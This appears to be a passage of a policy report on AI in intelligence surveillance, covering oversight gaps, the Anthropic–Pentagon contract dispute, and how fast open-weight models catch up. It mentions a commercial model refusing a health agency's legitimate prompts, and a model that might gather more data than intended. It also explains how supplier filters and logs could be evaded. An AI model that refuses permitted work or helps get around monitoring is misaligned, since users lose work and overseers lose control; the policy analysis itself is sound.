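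The government has also rescinded its main policy on AI in national security, which would have been harder to do if the policy had been a statute. The policy was a framework that the Biden administration issued in October 2024. It banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, and required risk assessments and a yearly inventory of high-impact uses. Patel writes that the framework had been rescinded by July 2026 and had never addressed how models affect masking, deletion and search rules.

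Secrecy has weakened the courts' role as well. As part of the April extension, Senator Ron Wyden secured an agreement to publish a secret FISA court ruling on how agencies had used Section 702. In October, Laperruque accused the government of breaking the law to conceal a rebuke from the court, which is probably the same ruling (*Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, 2026). While the text is secret, readers cannot judge how serious the misconduct was.

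DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA decides which models the June executive order covers, and that its deputy director wants it to have access to "all" models. The agency's hacking expertise makes it a sensible tester. But it also searches intercepted messages, so it may learn before anyone else how well a new model can search them, and no rule requires it to tell the FISA court. The NSA could remain the tester if it had to send surveillance-related results to the court and the intelligence committees at the same time as its own analysts received them.

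### Britain and the European exemptions

In Britain, a minister and an independent judicial commissioner must both approve a warrant for bulk interception. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office inspects the agencies afterwards, and a tribunal hears complaints. The agencies may examine intercepted material only when this is necessary and proportionate for a purpose listed in the warrant. This rule applies to searches by meaning as well as searches by name.

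British law, however, has a gap similar to the American one. Agents need a further warrant to examine messages if their search criteria refer to a person known to be in the British Islands and are meant to find that person's messages. A question about who is planning a blockade doesn't refer to a particular person, so it would not require the further warrant.

| System | Approval in advance | When stricter protection for people at home begins |
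|---|---|---|
| US, Section 702 | FISA court approves the procedures | When a search term identifies an American |
| US, Executive Order 12333 | No court | Varies by agency |
| UK, bulk interception | Minister and judicial commissioner approve the warrant | When search criteria refer to a person known to be in the British Islands |

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that British agencies use AI with few guardrails and that the government keeps exempting them from rules that apply to other public bodies. It says AI probably helps them analyse sentiment, map relationships and predict movements. Privacy International, a campaign group, had to rely on leaks, procurement notices and public statements, so its account of the tools is partly inference. The exemptions are easier to confirm. Freedom of information law excludes the agencies,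 and a minister can certify that national security exempts them from much of data protection law.

The commissioner's office has more access, but it can miss what an agency does not mention. In 2019 the commissioner, Adrian Fulford, wrote that MI5's use of intercepted data in one computer system was in effect in "special measures", a status given to failing British schools. MI5 had known about the system's risks for years before it told the commissioner. An unreported AI tool might be harder to find, because it can run on data the agency already holds without needing a new warrant.

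The national security exemption in the EU's AI Act depends on a system's purpose, so it covers a private contractor working for an intelligence agency. If police later use the same system to investigate ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use. An agency could therefore share a system's conclusions with the police while keeping the system outside the Act.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, does not require countries to apply it to activities that protect national security, but those activities must still respect international human rights law. That condition is partly enforceable in Europe, because people can take a government to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the court found Britain's earlier system of bulk interception unlawful, partly because no independent body had approved it.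 The United States also signed the convention, but Americans have no equivalent court.

### The agencies' case

Agencies need automation to read what they collect. If each of the roughly 350,000 Section 702 targets sent or received 100 messages a day, reading them at ten seconds each would occupy about 12,000 analysts for eight hours every day. In *The ethical problems of ‘intelligence–AI’*, Bellaby (2024) criticizes how agencies use AI but accepts that the volume of information has created a bottleneck in processing and analysis.

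Automated reading can also protect privacy, because a good filter keeps officials from looking at Americans' irrelevant messages. The FISA court found that some processing might strengthen privacy for this reason. Requiring people to do the sorting would expose more private conversations to more people.

The Section 702 programme is plainly useful. Michigan Public (2026) reported that, by the government's account, over three-fifths of the president's daily briefing draws on it. The Senate Republican leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* quotes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as warning that losing it would "significantly impair U.S. security". Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution*, written by former officials, calls it historically indispensable but says Congress should ask about AI before renewing it. Searches about Americans can also help those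 Americans, for instance when an agency looks for companies that foreign hackers have attacked. A warrant for such a search would be hard to get because the victim has done nothing wrong.

These are good reasons to renew the programme, but most concern its value as a whole. The oversight board reported in 2023 that agencies had not shown that their warrantless searches about Americans had "nearly as significant value". An exception for searches made to warn victims would answer the strongest objection to stricter rules.

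The argument from foreign competition is that rivals will adopt AI without waiting for court approval. China and Russia are investing heavily in it, and an American service that reads intercepted orders a day late may learn of an attack only after it starts. A state that falls behind may not find out until a crisis. It also cannot negotiate for equal limits, because nobody can verify how a foreign service uses its software.

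This argument is strong against delays in analysing foreign governments, but much weaker against recording how a model searches Americans' messages, since the log can run automatically and takes almost none of an analyst's time. The Chinese government's freedom to spy on its own citizens also gives it little advantage over the United States in understanding other countries. Mixed cases, such as a foreign agent using an American's account, are harder, and for those a short emergency exception would be better than no rule.

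The agencies can also point to their existing compliance systems. According to California Insider, the Justice Department's inspector general found in a 2025 report that the FBI was following its search rules better than before, but still called oversight "critical". Those improvements came largely from controls on typed searches, so they are weak evidence that the same controls work for AI.

Disclosing how a model works can help hostile intelligence services defeat it. If a service learned that the model handled one dialect badly, its officers could switch to that dialect. If it learned which phrases triggered alerts, it could avoid them or plant them in thousands of innocent messages. Agencies should therefore give details of methods and error rates to overseers with security clearance, and give the public less detail.

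### Duties that would cover AI

The duties below would apply to Section 702 material and to messages collected under Executive Order 12333. Congress would have to extend the FISA court's authority to cover the messages collected under the order, and the agencies would probably resist that change.

| Duty | What an agency would have to do | How evasion would show |
|---|---|---|
| Classified register of uses | List every AI system that reads intelligence data, with its sources, purpose and responsible official | Contracts, computing bills or user accounts for an unlisted system |
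| Logged purposes | Record each request and its reason, the searches the model ran, the records it opened and the people it named | Far more records opened than the requests explain; one reason pasted into hundreds of entries |
| Approval for analysis of whole populations | Get court approval for each type of analysis that covers many Americans' records | Many small jobs that together cover the same database |
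| Error testing | Test each system on realistic data before use and once a year afterwards | Field results much worse than test results; no wrong answers on file |
| Reports to legislators | Report uses, errors and violations every six months | Totals that differ from inspectors' logs or the system's own usage records |
| Public summary | Publish the types of use, legal interpretations and approximate numbers of Americans affected each year | A missed deadline; unchanged figures after a large rise in computing use |

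Keeping the register should be the easiest duty to introduce, because agencies had to make a similar inventory under the 2024 framework. An inspector should compile the bills and accounts independently, because an office that left a system off the register could also leave it out of those records.

Logs have to cover what the model does after the analyst submits a query. The system should also apply protections whenever an American appears in the answer, whatever the question was. In the port example, it would show the analyst the names of the 28 foreigners and mask those of the 12 Americans until the analyst gave a reason for seeing each one. If the model worked out a masked identity from a report, the system would treat its answer as a request to unmask that person. The system would sometimes fail to recognise an American, particularly since the NSA presumes that a target abroad is foreign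 if it cannot confirm their nationality. Inspectors could measure those failures by checking a random sample of answers.

The court could approve a type of analysis, such as finding victims of ransomware, for a year at a time, because asking a judge to approve every question would stop the work. The agency would need approval if the system read records about more than 10,000 Americans in any 90 days. All related jobs would be counted together so that an agency could not avoid the limit by splitting them. In an emergency, the agency could start at once and apply within 72 hours.

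The NSA has long refused to estimate how many Americans' messages it collects, arguing that counting them would itself require intruding on their privacy. That objection is weaker now, because an AI model could estimate the number from a sample and show officials only the total.

Error tests should include planted records with known answers, some of them written to mislead. They should also report how many innocent people the system flags, because when targets are rare, the large majority of flagged people can be innocent. These tests work for facts, such as whether two accounts belong to one person. Nobody can properly check predictions about who will become violent, so the rule should forbid any action against a person based on such a prediction alone.

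Legislators need staff who can check the evidence they receive. The intelligence committees could employ a few engineers with security clearance and let them run test requests on the live system. If a test request did not appear in the next report's totals, the committee would know that the logs were incomplete. Agency employees would also need legal protection for telling the committees about an unlisted system.

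The public summary has a precedent in existing law, which requires the government to publish an unclassified summary when an important FISA court interpretation has to stay secret (text on govinfo). A similar summary could disclose a ruling that a typed question counts as a query, without revealing which model the agency uses. The dispute over the court's unpublished ruling suggests that a deadline alone may achieve little, so the court's approval for a type of analysis could lapse automatically if the summary is more than 60 days late.

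## Limits that AI suppliers write into government contracts

Most of the duties proposed for intelligence agencies would need an act of Congress, which may take years or never pass. Until then, agencies can lawfully do many things their critics want to forbid. But they depend on private companies for the most advanced models, and a company can refuse to supply a model for a lawful use.

### How a supplier refuses

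A supplier can set limits on use in the contract or in a usage policy, a set of standing rules that customers agree to follow. It can also train the model to decline certain requests or run a filter that stops them. Unlike contracts and policies, these technical blocks don't depend on customers keeping their word, but they can stop legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

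Anthropic relied mostly on customers to follow its usage policy for Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security customers. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit". According to the order, a safeguard gave prompts a risk score, but it couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. Anthropic also couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems.

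### Anthropic's refusal

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Despite these bans, the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

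That autumn, while discussing a new platform called GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

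Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. He also offered to help the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, move to another supplier.

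The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for the designation, emailed Amodei about the unfinished contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

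The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The laws define a supply chain risk differently, and the courts reached opposite results.

In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in that case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Before the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model with hidden workings. It still said that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's comments to the press. Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand.

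On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the fullest account. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and two of the three judges held that the law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic has no remote switch, but it shapes each new version of Claude in training, and the Pentagon can't use an old version indefinitely. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its public advocacy.

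Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at covert subversion and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The majority's reading is awkwardly broad, since almost any supplier that trains a model to refuse something might meet the definition.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

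### Whether agencies still use Claude

For now, the September ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, while civilian agencies may use it. MeriTalk described the same split in April, when contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. Some contractors may drop Anthropic's products entirely. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers suggest that contractors assess whether to do so.

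It is less clear how much of Claude the Pentagon has removed. In March it gave its offices 180 days to remove it, a period that would have ended in early September. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, but in the California case the government argued that Anthropic had not lost its federal contracts. Lin also cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model around April. That would be a few weeks after the Pentagon called the company a security risk. It is unclear whether the NSA still uses Mythos.

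### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic, and published extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", essentially the term Anthropic had refused. The first version also barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities", where "these authorities" meant the Constitution and existing surveillance rules. A government lawyer could read that as banning only what was already illegal. Agencies can lawfully buy Americans' location records, so the wording might have let a model analyse them.

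On 2 March OpenAI published an addition to its Pentagon contract that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The Pentagon understands this to rule out deliberate tracking or monitoring with personal data it has bought. It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the original language had "left legitimate questions unanswered". The two sides had reportedly not signed the revision by 3 March (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns*, 2026).

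| | Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon | OpenAI's agreement, as revised |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance ban | Mass surveillance of Americans | Intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals |
| Purchased data | Amodei gave it as an example of the danger | Named in the contract |
| Intelligence agencies | Could use Claude | Need a new agreement |
| Safeguards in use | Risk scores that Anthropic can't see | Filters that OpenAI runs and updates |
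| Supplier's view of use | None directly | Filters, and staff with security clearances |

Tech Policy Press found it perplexing that OpenAI's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons seemed to match the demands that had caused Anthropic's deal to fail. One explanation is that OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's principle that it could use the AI for all lawful purposes, then recorded a shared understanding that these did not include mass domestic surveillance, whereas Anthropic wanted to forbid such surveillance even if it was lawful.

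OpenAI says it can verify compliance because the model runs only in the cloud, with the company's own filters, and because cleared engineers and researchers stay involved. This is an advantage over Anthropic's arrangement. If an office began matching thousands of phone records to names, a filter could flag the requests and a cleared employee could investigate. But OpenAI has not explained how much classified traffic its staff may read. The employee could not tell the public about a violation, and the only remedy OpenAI mentions is ending the contract.

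OpenAI's control over its filters could also expose it to the label that Anthropic received. The appeals court treated a supplier's power to shape what a model will do as a source of risk, and OpenAI can change a filter while the Pentagon is using the system. Bot Mutiny reports Henderson's warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

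*Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a March 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that safeguards matter more than a contract's wording. Its author works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, and would have preferred the company to leave weapons and spying to others. The author's main fear is a bureaucracy that never leaks or disobeys. East Germany needed an enormous staff and a network of informants to watch its citizens. If AI agents replaced the staff of the US tax agency, its leaders could investigate their political enemies, and the agents might be given names without the reasons for choosing them. The author wants companies to measure and track the risk of mass surveillance as they do the risks of hacking and biological weapons.

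The essay also argues that filters need not be perfect to detect mass surveillance, because it involves so much activity. If a filter catches one forbidden request in a thousand, an agency that makes a million separate searches will set it off about 1,000 times, though an official who looks up one person will almost certainly get through. This argument holds only if each search reaches the filter as a recognisable request. An agency could instead ask the model once for a program that matches phone records to names, then run the program somewhere else, where the filter would not check the searches.

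### Who should decide

The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, according to DW. The dispute was therefore largely about who may prohibit lawful uses of AI.

Voters can remove a president and courts can strike down a surveillance programme, but Anthropic's managers are unelected. If every supplier sets its own limits, the powers of the state depend on which company won the contract, and they may change when that company gets a new owner. A company with different politics could use the same freedom to refuse help with tracing neo-Nazis or enforcing tax law. People who applaud Anthropic's refusal would then need a reason to object beyond disliking that company's choice.

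The Pentagon also had practical worries. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier of critical AI makes operations uncertain if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company for permission to make an exception. A commander shouldn't have to wait for a company's answer. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but officials feared that a later version of Claude might have hidden limits based on Anthropic's moral views. Testing makes such limits less likely but doesn't rule them out.

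Amodei accepts that the government makes military decisions, but argues that where mass domestic surveillance is legal, it is only because "the law has not yet caught up" with AI. An agency can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Those records were less dangerous when people had to read them, and legislators never voted to let software turn them into a profile of anyone in the country. A supplier can refuse within a day to let its AI be used this way, while Congress has been slow to act on purchased data and its rules for Section 702 have similar gaps. Courts can help only if someone learns about the surveillance and sues, which secrecy usually prevents.

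Anthropic also had a technical reason. It told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Manufacturers often know about such faults before their customers do, and few people would want a manufacturer to keep selling a product for a use it believed was unsafe.

These positions are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests, because Lin, Amodei and the Pentagon all accept that the government may choose another supplier. A refusal amounts to a veto only if no other company has an adequate model, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many vendors to choose from. The availability of other vendors also weakens Anthropic's case, because a customer can escape the limit by changing supplier. Anthropic's refusal may have achieved more through publicity. OpenAI added its wording on purchased data within days of public criticism, and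 would have had less reason to do so if Anthropic had quietly signed.

The government is right about who should make the final decision, but Congress had not yet passed a law on this use. A supplier could respect that authority by refusing few uses, publishing its refusals before it signs a contract, and dropping each one when Congress passes a law on that use.

### Testing the words of a ban

Suppose a contract forbids "domestic mass surveillance" and says nothing more. Agency lawyers would have to decide what each word covers, probably in secret.

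"Domestic" could refer to people's location or to their legal status. Anthropic's ban protects "Americans", which includes an American reporter in Berlin but perhaps not a Japanese student in Ohio. OpenAI's clause might protect neither, because surveillance in Berlin may not be domestic and a student on a visa is not a "U.S. person", a term that mainly means citizens and permanent residents. Neither ban protects foreigners abroad, which the OpenAI essay acknowledges as a worry.

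There is no agreed number of people at which surveillance becomes "mass". An agency could look into 40 people at a time, 25,000 times, and cover a million people while describing each batch as a targeted inquiry. OpenAI's revised clause avoids this problem by omitting the word, so it could protect a single person. But the clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which might mean that the law already supports a complete ban, or that the ban covers only illegal surveillance and so adds almost nothing. The sentence on purchased data favours reading the clause as a complete ban, since buying such data is generally legal.

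The term "surveillance" may not cover analysis. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which OpenAI's clause cites, defines electronic surveillance mainly in terms of acquiring information. An agency could therefore use a model to sort messages it already held and say it had carried out no surveillance. OpenAI's wording also covers "tracking" and "monitoring", which helps, but compiling a single profile of someone's past might not count as either.

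The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave another gap. In the earlier port blockade example, an analyst asked about the organisers and the model named 40 people, 12 of them Americans. If the analyst was looking only for foreigners, the agency could say that naming the Americans was accidental. That excuse would be weaker if the analyst asked the same question every week.

A bare ban also leaves purchased data open to argument. OpenAI's clause names data that is "commercially acquired", but an agency can get similar records free from another agency, from a website or as a broker's sample. The clause introduces purchased data with the word "including", so it may cover those sources as well. A contract could remove the doubt:

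> In any 90-day period, the agency will not use the system to search, join or analyse records about more than 10,000 people who are in the United States or are US persons anywhere, unless a court has approved that type of analysis. Related jobs count together towards the limit. The limit applies however the agency obtained the records, and whether or not it was looking for those people.

The Pentagon would need an exception for ordinary administration, such as paying its own staff. The number is somewhat arbitrary, and it would allow a search of 9,000 activists, so the contract should separately forbid selecting people for their politics or religion. But an inspector could check a log against a number much more easily than against the word "mass".

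### What a contract cannot reach

Even a well-drafted clause binds only the parties that sign it. The Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI on the day it broke with Anthropic. Suppliers could all adopt the same clause, but competitors who agree on their terms of sale might break antitrust law. The OpenAI essay also points out that a contract with the Pentagon does not cover domestic agencies such as the FBI or Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

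Few suppliers could afford to refuse as Anthropic did. The company estimated that the government's measures, if they all took effect, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller company might accept any terms to avoid being labeled a supply chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court's ruling widens what counts as such a risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

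An agency can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. Some licences for these models restrict how they are used, but a developer that can't see a classified network couldn't detect a breach there. Anthropic was in much the same position with Claude Gov, except that it could refuse to supply the next version. An agency with an open-weight model could keep using it indefinitely and add newer models from other developers.

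Outsiders cannot verify any of these limits. OpenAI has published only extracts from its contract, and the requests are classified. The people whose records an agency searches are not parties to the contract, so they could rarely enforce it even if they learned of a breach. According to TechRadar, Brown argued that people's safety should not depend on "trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies". A supplier could reduce the need for that trust by requiring the agency's inspector general to check the logs against the clause each year and report to the congressional intelligence committees. Because the government would give the inspector access, the checks could continue after the supplier lost the contract if the next supplier asked for the same term.

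## How long each measure can work and which to adopt first

If a supplier turns an agency away, the agency can wait for a comparable open-weight model and download it. The length of that wait limits what any contract, company policy or law restricting models can achieve.

### How fast open-weight models catch up

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models in general ability. For each major open-weight model, Raschka took its score on an index that combines many tests, then found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29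 days since.

The 64-day delay matters more to a regulator, because a restriction on the closed model lost most of its effect once anyone could download an equivalent. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out 175 days after a closed model had reached the same score, but that delay matters only to users who avoid Chinese models. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case their own staff had sole access to the capability for longer.

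The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Barry works at Epoch AI, a research group, and used its index of cyber ability. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the index adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to a general set and assumes that scores follow a curve:

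Predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 0.1 and the model's capability is 10 points above the difficulty, it should score 73%. Software finds the C that best fits all of a model's results, so Epoch can compare models tested on different benchmarks. It repeats the calculation on 2,000 resampled sets of results to get a range of uncertainty. The index can't be used to tell whether hacking ability is improving faster than other skills, because Epoch scales it to rise at the same pace as its general index.

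A regulator would probably have had less time than the six to seven months that Mantell and Stewart (2026) give in *The Epoch Brief*. They count back from late October, but GLM-5.3's weights had been public for weeks by then. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that it gave only to selected defenders, on 7 April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) treats GLM-5.3 as the point at which a comparable model became public. On 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold the weights back for two weeks to test its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Z.ai kept to its schedule, the defenders' head start lasted a little under five months.

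Other estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary with the test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts an older model, GLM-5.2, four months behind closed models on 70 short tasks and just under seven on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. *How far behind are open models?* compares models across 17 benchmarks and gives a lag of roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be closer to the lag in real use.

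Neither Raschka nor Barry measured intelligence analysis, and AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes what may be the nearest proxy, a visual reasoning test in which models answer questions about 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months. Reading a satellite image also takes spatial reasoning, but the objects in it may be camouflaged and, unlike furniture, don't come with assembly instructions. A regulator could get a better figure by running its own threshold test on each new open-weight model. Until then, four to seven months is a reasonable guess for the lag, though it could be wrong by a factor of two.

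Forecasts are even less reliable. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei estimated in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and that Moonshot released a rival to the leading American models ten weeks later. A model's general ability isn't the same as its hacking skill, but GLM-5.3 followed within weeks.

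### The useful window

A restriction can only delay misuse between the day it takes effect and the day the capability becomes freely available. The length of this useful window depends on the lag and on how quickly people react:

Useful window = lag − time to notice the capability − time to bring the measure into force

Suppose the lag is 6.5 months, the middle of Barry's range, and officials need two months to notice what a new model can do. A company that then changes its policy in one month has 3.5 months of the lag left. An executive framework that takes two months to write, the time the June order allowed, has 2.5 months left. A statute that takes 12 months arrives 7.5 months too late.

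The table varies the lag and adds a fourth kind of measure, a law that Congress passed in advance, under which officials need only two weeks to designate a model. Every figure assumes that noticing takes two months.

| Lag | Company policy (1 month) | Executive framework (2 months) | New statute (12 months) | Law already in force (half a month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 month late | 2 months late | 12 months late | Half a month late |
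| 4 months | 1 month | Nothing | 10 months late | 1.5 months |
| 6.5 months | 3.5 months | 2.5 months | 7.5 months late | 4 months |
| 9 months | 6 months | 5 months | 5 months late | 6.5 months |
| 12 months | 9 months | 8 months | 2 months late | 9.5 months |

If the lag is two months, as Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro, every measure would take effect too late. Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability at four months since January 2026. With that lag, a company's measure could work for one month, and an executive framework would still be too late. A new statute would be too late in every row of the table. Even if officials noticed on the day of release, the lag would have to be more than a year for the statute to be of any use.

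Spotting a model's skills for intelligence work sooner takes less effort than speeding up legislation. If a developer tests for these skills before release, no time is lost in noticing them, and with a 6.5-month lag the company's policy can work for 5.5 months. If four months pass before anyone realises that a model sold for office work can also trace people, the company's policy can work for 1.5 months and the government's for half a month.

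Each new model starts another period in which access can be limited. A law already in force, or a company's standing policy, could give officials four months with this year's best model and four with its successor, although neither model would stay out of other people's reach.

New limits on models probably come too late for some skills. Lermen and colleagues identified anonymous account holders with ordinary commercial models that were on sale by early 2026. Open-weight models, which lag commercial ones by four to seven months, could probably do similar work by the autumn. New limits would be more useful for capabilities that models don't yet have, such as agents that combine many kinds of records about a whole population.

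Models also become "freely available" more gradually than the formula implies. The largest open-weight models need expensive computers, and Epoch AI has found that frontier performance takes up to a year to reach models that fit on consumer hardware. A foreign ministry can use the weights on the day they are released, but a stalker with no technical skill may have to wait until somebody builds an app, although renting an open-weight model online takes only a few minutes.

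### What spreads more slowly than models

When the models spread, private data stays with its holders unless someone sells, shares or steals it. This includes an agency's intercepts, a phone company's location history and a police force's case files.

Computing power is a weaker barrier and is getting weaker. AISI compared the cost of hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. If the cost of identification fell in the same proportions, the $1 million to $4 million bill for running the Hacker News agent on a million accounts would fall to between $400,000 and $1.6 million with GLM-5.2, or between $22,000 and $90,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Nobody has measured whether it would. Still, computing power kept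 out everyone except states in early 2026, and it may soon keep out very few firms.

Integration takes longer. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) writes that the costs of converting a civilian model to military use include developing the application, joining the model to military hardware, testing it and making it work with existing defence systems. An intelligence service also has to fit the model to old databases, separate classified networks and rules on who may see what. Hickey also argues that general-purpose models lower these costs, since a model that answers customers' questions can be adapted to intelligence analysis.

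Trained staff may take the longest to acquire. An intelligence service can download a model in an afternoon, but it takes years to train analysts who would think to ask whether the cars outside Tarn Optics belong to roofing contractors. A government without such analysts can still search its whole population, but it will make more mistakes, which will harm the people it wrongly flags.

Staff shortages and the work of connecting old databases mostly slow down large organisations. A blackmailer has no such databases to connect and needs to be right only once. Quotas and identity checks also do little against a single lookup, so delays of any kind give the least protection to private individuals with one determined pursuer. These people depend more on warnings and on limits on data.

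### Comparing the measures

The times and ratings below are rough judgements, for a government that already has a draft in hand.

| Measure | Time to adopt | Who must agree | Cost | Value after models spread | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company access tiers and quotas | 1 month | The provider | Lost sales; delays for honest users | Low | Fair, if auditors can read logs |
| Executive testing and early-access framework | 2 months | The president and agencies | Later releases; an advantage for insiders | Low | Poor while the criteria are secret |
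| Limits in government contracts | 1 to 3 months | The supplier and the agency | Possibly the contract | Low | Poor on classified networks |
| Audits of use | 3 to 6 months by agreement; 12 or more by law | Providers, or a legislature | High, with a risk to customers' privacy | Medium; covers hosted models only | Good, with a second sample |
| Incident reports | 1 month by agreement; 12 or more by law | Providers, or a legislature | Low | Medium; covers hosted models only | Poor, because silence can look like good conduct |
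| Limits on selling bulk personal data | 12 months or more | A legislature | High for brokers and app makers | High | Fair, if officials pose as buyers |
| Registers and logs inside agencies | 3 months by order; 12 or more by law | The president, or Congress | Low | High | Good for cleared inspectors; poor for the public |
| Training and warnings for likely targets | 1 month to begin | Nobody | Moderate | High | Fair, by trying to identify volunteers before and after |

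The restrictions that can be adopted fastest lose their value soonest. Data limits and duties on agencies stay useful much longer, but most of them require legislation, which can take 12 months or more or never be enacted. The 2024 House bill on agencies' data purchases, for example, never became law.

A government that adopts the measures one by one, from quickest to slowest, will therefore run out of time before it reaches the ones that last. It should start the slow measures at once and rely on the quick ones until the slow ones take effect. Logging inside agencies is the one quick measure that also lasts, because a president can order it within months and it stays useful whatever happens to open-weight models.

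### Restricting access or adapting to it

Some people want to prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading at all. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a strategy based on nuclear nonproliferation, in which governments would track advanced chips, developers would secure model weights, and safeguards would stop models from helping attackers. If one misuse could kill millions of people, delaying it by a few months is much worse than preventing it.

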